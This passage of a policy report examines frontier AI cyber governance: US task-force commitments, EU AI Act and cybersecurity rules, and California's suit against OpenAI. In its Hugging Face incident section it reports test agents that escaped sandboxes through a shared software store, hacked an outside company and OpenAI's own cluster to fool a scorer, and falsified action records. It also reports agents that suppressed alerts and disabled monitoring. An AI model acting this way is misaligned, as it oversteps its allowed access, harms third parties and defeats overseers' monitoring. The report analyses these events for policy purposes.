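The administration's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, oversees the follow-up. Trump announced on 4 October that the Director of National Intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for working out how the government should handle advanced AI. It also commissioned a report on AI risks, including risks to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure (Gold,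 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), and told companies to report incidents in which their models go rogue (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

The accord had no dates until the task force met the six companies on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company has now agreed to do.

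| What the company will do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring minimum standards for those controls into force | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

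These commitments address a different danger than the June order does. The White House said the controls are meant to ensure that models don't "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. That concerns models acting against their developers' wishes. The commitments don't restrict which customers may use a model that is good at hacking.

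A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. The auditor has no deadline for finishing, and nothing in the list commits the company to publishing the results. Each company also writes its own minimum standards, so six auditors could approve six quite different sets of controls. Still, the dates improve on September, because journalists and members of Congress can ask each company in January whom it hired and what the auditor may see.

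### Bills in Congress

Congress could replace these voluntary arrangements with law but hasn't. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, from opposite parties, were circulating a draft of a Great American AI Act by June.

Trahan also co-sponsors the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight of the most advanced models under civilian leadership. She argues that this work belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned", not inside the national security apparatus. A civilian agency would be well suited to holding hearings, handling appeals and publishing rules, but it would still need the NSA's help to judge whether a model could break into a well-defended network.

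Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, is an early attempt to address frontier AI risks and the government's power to restrict models. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would then have to reintroduce unfinished bills.

### When a developer declines or disagrees

A developer that refuses to take part can release its model on schedule without breaking the order. Before release, the NSA would have trouble even deciding whether to designate a closed model it couldn't test. After release, it could use the model like any other customer, but the safeguards would block some of the most informative tests. Voluntary review therefore gives the government early access to a version with the safeguards off, which it can't easily get otherwise. Officials can use that access to warn the agencies and infrastructure operators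 most at risk.

The situation is less clear if a company hands over its model and then disagrees with the findings. Suppose the NSA concludes on day 25 that a model can attack power grids, while the developer believes its classifiers will block such requests. Section 3 sets no standard for passing and no procedure for extending the review or settling the dispute. On day 31 the developer could give the model to its partners, and officials would have to use another law or persuade the developer to wait.

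The Trump administration has already imposed export controls on Anthropic. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these controls were an implicit threat to every other developer. Its paper *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the review programme is voluntary "in name only". OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, but it agreed to limit GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's best models were offline.

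An essay in Just Security points out that the president could not impose mandatory review without authority from Congress, and expects that courts would quickly stop an attempt. This gives developers some protection, but it takes time. In June, Commerce withdrew its controls on Anthropic before any court ruled. A company losing sales every day may prefer to comply with a demand, even if it could eventually defeat it in court.

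The review process resembles a licensing system in the pressure it puts on American companies, but its coverage is narrower. It protects the public less than licensing would, because a developer can avoid review by publishing its weights, whereas a licensing law could require every developer to submit its models. It is also in some ways harder on companies that cooperate. An applicant for a licence normally gets published criteria, a decision with reasons and a right of appeal, and OpenAI had none of these in June.

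Developers may also find it harder to decline review over time. Ropes & Gray expects that if most large developers take part, customers and officials could come to treat review as the normal standard of care, and a company that stays out would have to explain why. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes that the order rules out a licensing agency but creates a benchmark that such an agency would need. A later Congress could make review compulsory without having to create its own benchmark.

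In the meantime, the government could publish what happens if the 30 days run out and the two sides disagree. It could name the official who decides whether to ask for a delay, limit the delay's length, and promise the developer written reasons, classified if necessary. Companies willing to cooperate would then know what they were agreeing to before they handed over a model, though these steps would not force a reluctant company to wait.

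## The European Union's AI Act and cybersecurity laws

The European Union legally requires AI developers to do some of what the US government asks of them. Its AI Act covers the companies that develop the most capable models. The Cyber Resilience Act covers companies that sell software and connected devices, and the NIS2 Directive covers hospitals, power companies and other operators of essential services. All three laws are older than Mythos Preview. If an attacker used a dangerous model to break into a hospital's server, they could apply to the model's developer, the software's seller and the hospital. Yet the EU's own cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to wait until September 2026 to test a Mythos model.

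### Cyber offence in the Code of Practice

The AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These models are about as capable as the most advanced ones, and their risks could spread widely enough to harm public safety, health or the European market. CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, lists four main duties for their providers: testing the models, assessing and reducing the systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and securing the models against intruders. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) explains that the Act applies to providers anywhere in the world if they place a model on the EU market.

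The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns these duties into detailed steps. Signing is voluntary, and most of the relevant companies, including Anthropic, have signed. A company that hasn't signed must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

Signatories must examine every such model for four risks, including cyber offence, which the Code defines as "risks from enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems". The definition includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and making attacks more damaging, for example by automating the search for flaws and the writing of exploits. So, unlike many company policies, the Code covers help for skilled attackers as well as beginners.

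A company first writes scenarios of how its model might enable attacks. It then tests the model, partly through open-ended exploration that might reveal unexpected abilities, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be.

The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For cyber offence, it needs measurable capability tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. It also has to leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something or the safeguards fail. If the risk is too high, the company must not continue developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk. The requirement for an unreached tier could be awkward for OpenAI, because its Preparedness Framework has only two cyber thresholds, High and Critical, and Astra has crossed both. If OpenAI used the same levels to comply with the Code, it would have to add a tier above Critical.

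Each company still sets its own tiers, so the Code doesn't settle what words like "hardened" mean. But the company has to justify its decision in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It may redact the report only where national security law requires redaction. A classified assessment by the US National Security Agency might fall under that exception.

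The safeguards have to withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning. Developers of open-weight models will find this standard much harder to meet, because users can strip out the refusals. The Code's examples of safeguards include filtering the training data, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and giving only vetted users access at first. GGI, a network of professional firms, points out that Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview in this way.

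Companies also have to protect a model's weights from insiders and outside criminals. The Code describes the outsiders as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. This commitment covers unauthorised access as well as theft, so it would apply to a leak like the one through Anthropic's contractor. It does not apply to a model less capable than one that anybody can download, which is reasonable because a thief would gain little. But as open-weight models improve, companies may no longer have to protect models they restricted only months earlier.

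After a serious incident, the first report is due soon after the company learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved.

| What the model helped to cause | Time limit for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
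| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |

These limits are demanding. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the 2025 espionage campaign, so under the five-day limit its first report would have been due halfway through that work.

The rules on release are looser. Companies need not send the AI Office the Model Report until the day they put the model on the market. If the Office trusts the company, it can accept an interim version that day and the full report up to 15 working days later. Companies must tell the Commission earlier that they are developing such a model, and the Commission can ask questions, but the Code sets aside no time for officials to test it. The American programme gives officials up to 30 days for testing, though it is voluntary and the European law is binding.

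### What the Commission can enforce

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could therefore be fined up to €900 million.

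The Commission can also demand information, get access to a model for testing, require safeguards, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with companies as the Commission's "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases in which talks are not enough.

An amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July, six days before these powers began. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The powers over general-purpose models started on time. Delaying the high-risk rules matters for security because they cover AI systems used in critical infrastructure, which have their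 own cybersecurity rules.

Staffing may limit enforcement more than the law does. Only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, though national authorities can ask it to act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a Pour Demain report that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising these models by 2030. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, the Commission was recruiting in August for 40 new posts in two units, one of which deals with cyberattacks and loss of control.

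### Product makers and operators

The Cyber Resilience Act applies in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. Before then, companies mostly shared such information voluntarily, as Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) note in *Get Ready*.

According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of an attack and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and the final report on a severe incident is due within a month. Manufacturers report through an online platform run by ENISA to a national incident response team, and normally to ENISA at the same time. The national team passes the reports to its counterparts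 wherever the product is on sale, but in exceptional cases it can wait if sharing them would be a security risk.

Organisations that support open-source software will have a narrower duty to report than manufacturers. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page says they will use the platform "once applicable", which suggests that their duty starts later.

The duty's main limit is that it applies only to flaws already under attack. When Calif reported the PHP flaw in August, nobody was known to have used it, so a report like Calif's would not trigger the duty even today. The limit keeps ENISA from holding a list of every unpatched flaw in Europe, since such a list would carry the same risk as the American clearinghouse. But the reports, like CISA's catalogue, come too late to protect the first victims.

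The rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, twenty months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Manufacturers will then have to design products securely, handle vulnerabilities throughout a product's life and provide timely patches.

NIS2 requires operators in 18 sectors, including health, energy, transport and water, to manage the risks to their networks, prevent incidents or limit the damage, and report significant incidents to national authorities. Because NIS2 is a directive, each country has to write it into national law. In July 2026, the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was still calling on member states to do so "as a matter of urgency". The plan also urges operators to install patches faster, but NIS2 is based on risk and sets no fixed deadline for patching.

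### One flaw under three laws

Suppose an American company finishes a model in January 2027 and keeps it off the European market. The model finds a flaw in a remote-access gateway, a device that lets staff log in from home. A Dutch company makes the gateway, and a large Belgian hospital uses it.

| What happens | Who owes what | Law |
|---|---|---|
| The American company tests its model | A signatory of the Code assesses and reduces the risks; other companies' duties are unclear | AI Act, if it applies |
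| The model finds the flaw | Nobody has to tell anybody | None |
| The company chooses to tell the Dutch maker | The maker has no duty to report the flaw yet, and its duty to handle vulnerabilities starts in December 2027 | None yet |
| An attacker uses the flaw and the maker finds out | The maker warns its national response team and ENISA within 24 hours, and informs affected users | Cyber Resilience Act |
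| The maker releases a patch | The maker sends a final report within 14 days; the hospital decides when to install the patch as part of managing its risks | Cyber Resilience Act, NIS2 |
| The attack seriously disrupts the hospital | The hospital reports to its national authority | NIS2 |
| The American company learns that its model was involved | A signatory reports to the AI Office within two or five days, depending on the damage | AI Act, if it applies |

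In April, it was unclear whether the AI Act applied to a withheld model. According to GMT8 Press, a Commission spokesman said that Anthropic had to assess and reduce the risks of a service even if it didn't offer the service in Europe, because it had committed to the Code. The Code partly supports this, since signatories promise to manage risks during development and use as well as after release. But a signatory doesn't have to submit a Model Report until it places the model on the market, so the AI Office might know very little about Anthropic's model.

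Lawyers were less sure than the spokesman. The Act also covers some cases in which people in the EU use an AI system's output. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* calls it unclear whether this would include a model that is blocked in Europe but used to hack European computers. It adds that Anthropic could probably rely on a research exemption if needed. Supplying the model to even a few European customers would make it much easier to argue that it is on the market.

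There is no such argument for the second row. The American company can report the flaw privately, as Anthropic and OpenAI usually do, but none of the three laws stops it from keeping the flaw secret or sharing it with an American agency. NIS2 requires member states to adopt national policies on coordinated disclosure, but those policies don't oblige a finder in California to report anything. The Belgian hospital therefore depends on the company's goodwill for a warning when it would help most.

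Even if the company tells the maker, the hospital may not learn of the flaw until the patch comes out or an attack begins. It then needs someone who can install the patch without interrupting care. The Commission says applying fixes is the greater challenge.

### ENISA's wait for Mythos

Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos Preview by April, but EU institutions had no access to it. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reports that Washington opposed wider access on security grounds. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, objected that Europe could not claim strategic autonomy if Washington decided which models it could see.

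OpenAI was more forthcoming and offered the Commission access to a new model through George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led its talks with the EU. Osborne said that OpenAI had also begun contacting member states. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* adds that Anthropic had declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA the week before, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

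Commission officials went to San Francisco at the end of May to ask Anthropic for access, and within days the company offered ENISA a place in Project Glasswing. An ENISA official confirmed that the agency could not yet use the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, although some reports treated the offer as access. The EU first had to set up a secure way of using the model. According to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, the two sides were also negotiating how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European staff used the model. The United States then issued its export-control order.

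On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5, three months after selected partners received it. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* notes that ENISA did not get the newer version, 5.1. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that the agency already had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and had also received GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had released Astra to the public a week earlier, so ENISA's access to it was not much of a privilege unless the agency's version had fewer safeguards.

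Eight weeks later, anyone could download the comparable Kimi K3.1 Pro. This gave ENISA a head start of less than two months. The first Mythos 5 partners had almost five, apart from the interruption in June. The EU caused some of the delay because it needed time to arrange secure access. Caution was reasonable for an agency that handles reports of flaws that attackers are already exploiting, but the EU could have prepared the arrangements before it was offered access.

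The law gave the EU little right to any of this. Since August, the Commission has been able to compel a company to provide a model, but only to evaluate the model and its risks. That power doesn't entitle ENISA or a hospital to use the model to find flaws. Independent researchers are in a somewhat better position under the Code. Signatories must give enough of them free access to a model on the market, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and publish the criteria for choosing the researchers. This access is also for studying the model's risks, and an AI company may refuse a power company that wants to use the model to scan its own software.

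### Would enforcement be enough?

The Commission thinks the existing laws are a solid framework "if implemented effectively". CEPS (2026), a think tank in Brussels, agrees that the legal text already mostly covers the problem. They have a good case, because NIS2 already requires operators to deal with the basic failings behind most break-ins. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will also make manufacturers responsible for fixing security flaws in their products, which many customers can't count on now. A Belgian hospital would gain more from a second person to install patches than from a new law on cyber-capable models, which would take years to negotiate.

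Unlike the American system, the AI Act also gives the Commission a published legal basis for making a company restrict a dangerous model. A company facing such an order would know which duties it had allegedly broken, whereas Anthropic did not in June.

Enforcement would still leave two problems. The Act gives companies a reason to keep their strongest models out of Europe, because some of their duties begin only when they place a model on the market. European defenders then can't use the model, while attackers elsewhere may still be able to use it against them. The other problem is that a recall order for an open-weight model would come too late to achieve much, even though publishing weights in Europe probably counts as placing the model on the market.

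The laws also don't define who counts as a trusted user. The Code recommends staged access for vetted users but leaves the vetting to companies. CEPS objects that Glasswing's early access went to companies such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, which were already large enough to be involved. The Commission complains that companies don't explain their criteria clearly. That criticism was fairer in July, before Anthropic published its requirements. But a European grid operator applying for Anthropic's top tier may still need US government approval.

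The Commission plans to publish a "Blueprint" for access in the last quarter of 2026. It is meant to set out criteria for different kinds of organisation, such as public authorities, critical infrastructure operators and researchers, and to plan for a company or foreign government withdrawing a model. The Commission would also consider buying access jointly with member states. This could give ENISA a starting point for the next negotiation. But the Blueprint will not bind providers, so a company could still refuse access.

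Responsibility is also split between AI and cybersecurity offices. In the Belgian case, the American company would report to the AI Office, the Dutch maker to a response team and ENISA, and the hospital to a national authority. Each could treat one model's attacks on many hospitals as an isolated incident. The Commission's plan keeps evaluations of a model's risks apart from ENISA's tests of how well models help defenders. Separating the work makes sense because the two jobs need different skills, but an evaluator who learns that a model can break into a common type of gateway has information that ENISA needs quickly. The Commission could settle in advance what the AI Office may pass on and how soon, while protecting the confidential parts of companies' reports.

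## The Hugging Face break-in and models in use before release

Most European and American rules on AI models start to apply around the time a model is released. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack when hundreds of agents, copies of a model that use software tools to work on a task, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

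### From a test to a break-in

The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to exploit the flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. The agents were supposed to work alone, but they could all fetch software from the same internal store.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began two months earlier, in May, when agents in training started leaving each other messages in the store and found a way through it to the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both in late May. In early July, heavy agent activity crashed the store. The leaders who handled the crash did not know about the messages or what they meant. Their staff rebuilt the store, which happened to delete the messages, and OpenAI restarted its hacking tests.

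By 8 July, the agents had a new message board. OpenAI later invited three outsiders to investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board by 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. These agents used login credentials that people had left exposed online, along with several zero-days, and ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers.

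Hugging Face detected the intruders and shut them out. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the intruders reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company had found no tampering with the models it offers to the public. OpenAI's own alarm went off only on 19 July. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI connected the two events the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July.

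### What the agents were after

OpenAI's first explanation was that the agents wanted the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found a different motive, connected to the fact that some ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the flaw cannot be exploited. Before July, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198.

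Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret string for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the string. They therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the agents gained nothing by breaking in.

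Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. A few agents refused. Some also learned to falsify records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contain examples of this. These were all small trials, and the agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to deceive the scorer and only rarely people.

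OpenAI chose the dates of the investigation and agreed to seven questions, which did not cover its safeguards, its response or the attack on its own systems. It could also redact confidential information, though the investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They had six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on AI, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had taken part in the attack and accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators could not run new tests on the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it. Their findings on who took part and why are fairly solid, since they are based on the agents' own messages and reasoning. The investigation did not independently assess whether OpenAI handled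 the matter well.

### Why no access rule applied

Access programmes such as Daybreak check a developer's customers, but in this case OpenAI was using the model only internally. The government review under Executive Order 14409 takes place before a release, and OpenAI had no release planned.

OpenAI had also reduced the safeguards on purpose, to measure the models' full ability, as CAISI does in its own tests. That is a good reason to switch off refusals but not monitoring, because a second AI system can read an agent's reasoning and alert security staff without affecting the agent's score. OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. It found afterwards that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the models' tendency to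 attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software used for ChatGPT. OpenAI designed the test that measured this reduction after the incident, so the result may be weak evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour.

Meta, like OpenAI, lost control of a model in testing. In early August, it disclosed that the model, still in development, had reached the internet and hacked another organisation's system. Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) explains that an independent testing company had misconfigured the test. A third-party tester can therefore add a weak point, as Anthropic's contractor did when outsiders got into Mythos Preview. The Decoder reports that Anthropic described agents escaping their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR documented dozens more incidents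 across the major AI companies.

### Bad containment or bad goals?

The July incident can be read as a human failure. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that 17,600 recorded actions "do not make a rogue AI", and distinguishes what the models did from what the systems around them allowed. OpenAI told the models to hack, gave them impossible tasks, left the monitors off and connected every sandbox to one shared service. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns about OpenAI, also stresses the decisions that staff made at each stage.

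On this reading, regulators should treat an AI company somewhat like a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses. They would set standards for isolating models under test, require monitoring, and make sure warnings reach someone who can stop the work. They would not need a theory of the model's goals, and an inspector could easily check whether the monitoring was switched on.

On the other reading, the incident is evidence about how the models pursue goals. Nobody told them to attack Hugging Face, and many did so after noting that it was wrong. OpenAI's review of a training run that contributed to the main model found that agents increasingly probed systems they should not have, and that training reinforced this behaviour. The blog Planned Obsolescence published one investigator's personal view that this was "a major warning shot" and might be the last. If this reading is right, better sandboxes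 only postpone the problem, because customers and staff will eventually give similar models real passwords and an internet connection.

Regulators who accept this would also have to look at training. They might ask whether a company had rewarded cheating, and whether it had tested what its agents do when a task is impossible. METR wants companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst, including the "motives" behind them and how training produced those motives. Requiring this by law would be much harder than requiring monitors, because there is no agreed test for a model's motives.

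The readings are compatible, since the agents probably tried to get out because of their training and succeeded because containment was poor. Containment is the more urgent fix because companies know roughly how to do it, but they should not rely on it alone. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its controls, another research model found a gap in a restricted training environment and the company's kill switch failed.

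### State laws that reach internal use

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first American law to cover some internal use. According to TensorFeed, it applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A small research model can therefore fall outside the law even if it is very good at hacking.

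New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows California's law in many respects. The table lists its main terms as Governor Kathy Hochul announced them when she signed it in December 2025.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Risk assessment | Publish a safety framework; send the state summaries of the risks of internal use, by default every three months | Publish safety protocols |
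| Report a serious incident | Within 15 days of discovering it, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger | Within 72 hours of determining that it happened |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also review its safeguards before it uses a model "extensively internally". It is unclear whether running a research model through a hacking test counts as extensive use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document, covers internally deployed models only "in some cases".

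The law's definition of a reportable incident is even narrower. Three of the four kinds it lists require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, which in practice means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Nothing like that happened at Hugging Face. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The falsified records come closest to this, but the agents mostly meant to fool an automated scorer. OpenAI could argue that fooling a scorer is not deceiving the developer, while California could reply that the scorer and the records both belonged to OpenAI.

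OpenAI made its role public two days after its alarm, sooner than either law would have required, so the deadlines matter less here than the definition of a reportable incident. If a company may decide that a break-in at another firm is not reportable, the next company whose model causes one may not disclose it. Lawmakers could fix this by expanding the definition to include any unauthorised access to an outside computer by a developer's own model, whether or not anyone was hurt.

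SB 53 also lets the state fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework. The fine covers only promises in that framework, but OpenAI's promise to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has adequate standards is in its voluntary Preparedness Framework. Some safety experts told Fortune (2026) in July that the models might already have reached the Critical level.

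### When nobody told the agent to break in

If an OpenAI employee had done what the agents did, prosecutors would have had a straightforward case. The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. The access in July was plainly unauthorised, but intent is harder to establish because it must be the intent of a person or a company, and an AI agent is neither. An agent's written remark that an attack is "unauthorized" does not show what anyone at OpenAI intended.

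American courts sometimes attribute an employee's intent to the employer, but that rule was made for human employees. Prosecutors would probably have to show that someone at OpenAI wanted the intrusion or knew it was practically certain. The team that saw agents reach the internet in May had a warning, but missing a warning normally counts only as carelessness. A company that kept running the same agents in the same way after several break-ins would have a weaker defense, because it could no longer claim to be surprised.

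The same Act lets victims sue for damages, but it requires the same intent and rules out claims for the negligent design of software. Hugging Face would do better with an ordinary negligence claim. It would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused its losses. OpenAI's admission about the monitors would help show that its precautions were inadequate. AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, also stops anyone who developed or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The victim still has to prove that a person or company was at fault.

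Not For Private Gain writes that Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement. Hugging Face has otherwise cooperated with OpenAI, which gave it access to OpenAI's restricted cyber models. Cooperation is understandable between two firms that depend on each other's goodwill, but a small business whose server was damaged would have less to gain from it and less money for lawyers. Making developers pay for break-ins by their agents regardless of fault would help such victims. It would also give developers a reason to test in better sandboxes, although it might discourage some useful testing.

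### What California has to prove

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He avoided the problem of criminal intent by relying on the state's unfair competition law and the old doctrine of public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as the defendants. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes Bonta calling the attack "entirely foreseeable".

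For the deception part of its case, California has to show that OpenAI's public statements about safety were likely to mislead people, but not that OpenAI meant to mislead them. The state's most striking allegation is that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The gap alone proves little, since most companies don't announce every mishap in a test. It becomes serious if OpenAI's public statements suggested that the 27 were the whole list, or that its controls generally worked.

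The nuisance claim looks harder to prove. California has to show that OpenAI substantially and unreasonably interfered with a right the public shares, and that this affects a community or a considerable number of people. The July attack hit a few companies. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta points instead to the risk to critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. A court would have to accept that a danger that has so far done limited damage is already a nuisance. OpenAI can answer that it has since fixed the worst problems, leaving the judge little to correct. Bonta can cite OpenAI's own October report that agents used inside the company were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

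OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit seems to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. That may be true, but it is a weak defence. Much of the evidence, however, comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. In its August account, the company concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. A company that had published less would be harder to sue, so the case may discourage disclosure. Wijk and colleagues were also aware that their report might discourage companies from inviting investigators. A legal duty to disclose would reduce this problem, because companies that stayed silent would be breaking the law.

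The fines would be small unless the court counts many violations. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total. They would owe far more if each misled customer counted as a violation. California also wants restitution, any profits from the alleged violations and, most importantly, a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it operates.

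### OpenAI's new controls

By late August, OpenAI required monitoring of a model's reasoning in all training and tests involving tools if the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff have to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a fuller system covering research, use by staff and public release.

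Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers. If monitoring detects that a model has got online, the job stops automatically. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the post, adds that OpenAI can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

Cutting off the internet is sensible, but the new rule works only if OpenAI also secures every service that a sandbox can reach. The ExploitGym sandboxes had no direct internet connection either, and the agents got out through the software store. The 35-second shutdown is also useful, since the kill switch failed in September. But the 35 seconds are counted from when somebody gives the order, and in July eight days passed between the break-in and OpenAI's alarm. The automatic stop and the wider monitoring would probably have made more difference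 than a faster switch.

OpenAI has also begun to use safety cases, the structured, evidence-based arguments that aviation and nuclear power rely on to show that an activity is acceptably safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so the present documents may fall well short of what aircraft makers must produce.

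The last change adds a review before a research model passes to staff use and another before release. This closes a gap, since employees can give a model access to code, email and company systems long before any customer sees it. The reviews might not have prevented the July attack, though, because the main model was still in research and under test, a stage when safety depends on the sandbox and the monitors.

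Outsiders can check little of this. OpenAI has admitted assessors from four organisations, who work within a scope agreed with the company. SB 53 gives California summaries of the risks of internal use, but it keeps them out of public records and requires no inspection or audit. It also protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers, which helps only if one of them notices a problem and is willing to report it. Bonta's office can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and its investigation has already produced the figure of 80 incidents. For now, OpenAI could drop most of these controls without breaking any law. A judgment or settlement in California could make them binding on OpenAI and appoint someone to inspect them, but it wouldn't bind Meta or Anthropic.

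## Proposals for permanent oversight

The companies' access programmes, OpenAI's controls on testing and the White House's review of new models could all end without any change in the law. Some proposals for more permanent measures would give the government power over dangerous models or set rules for who gets early access to them. Others focus on the software that attackers exploit.

### A legal power to stop a model

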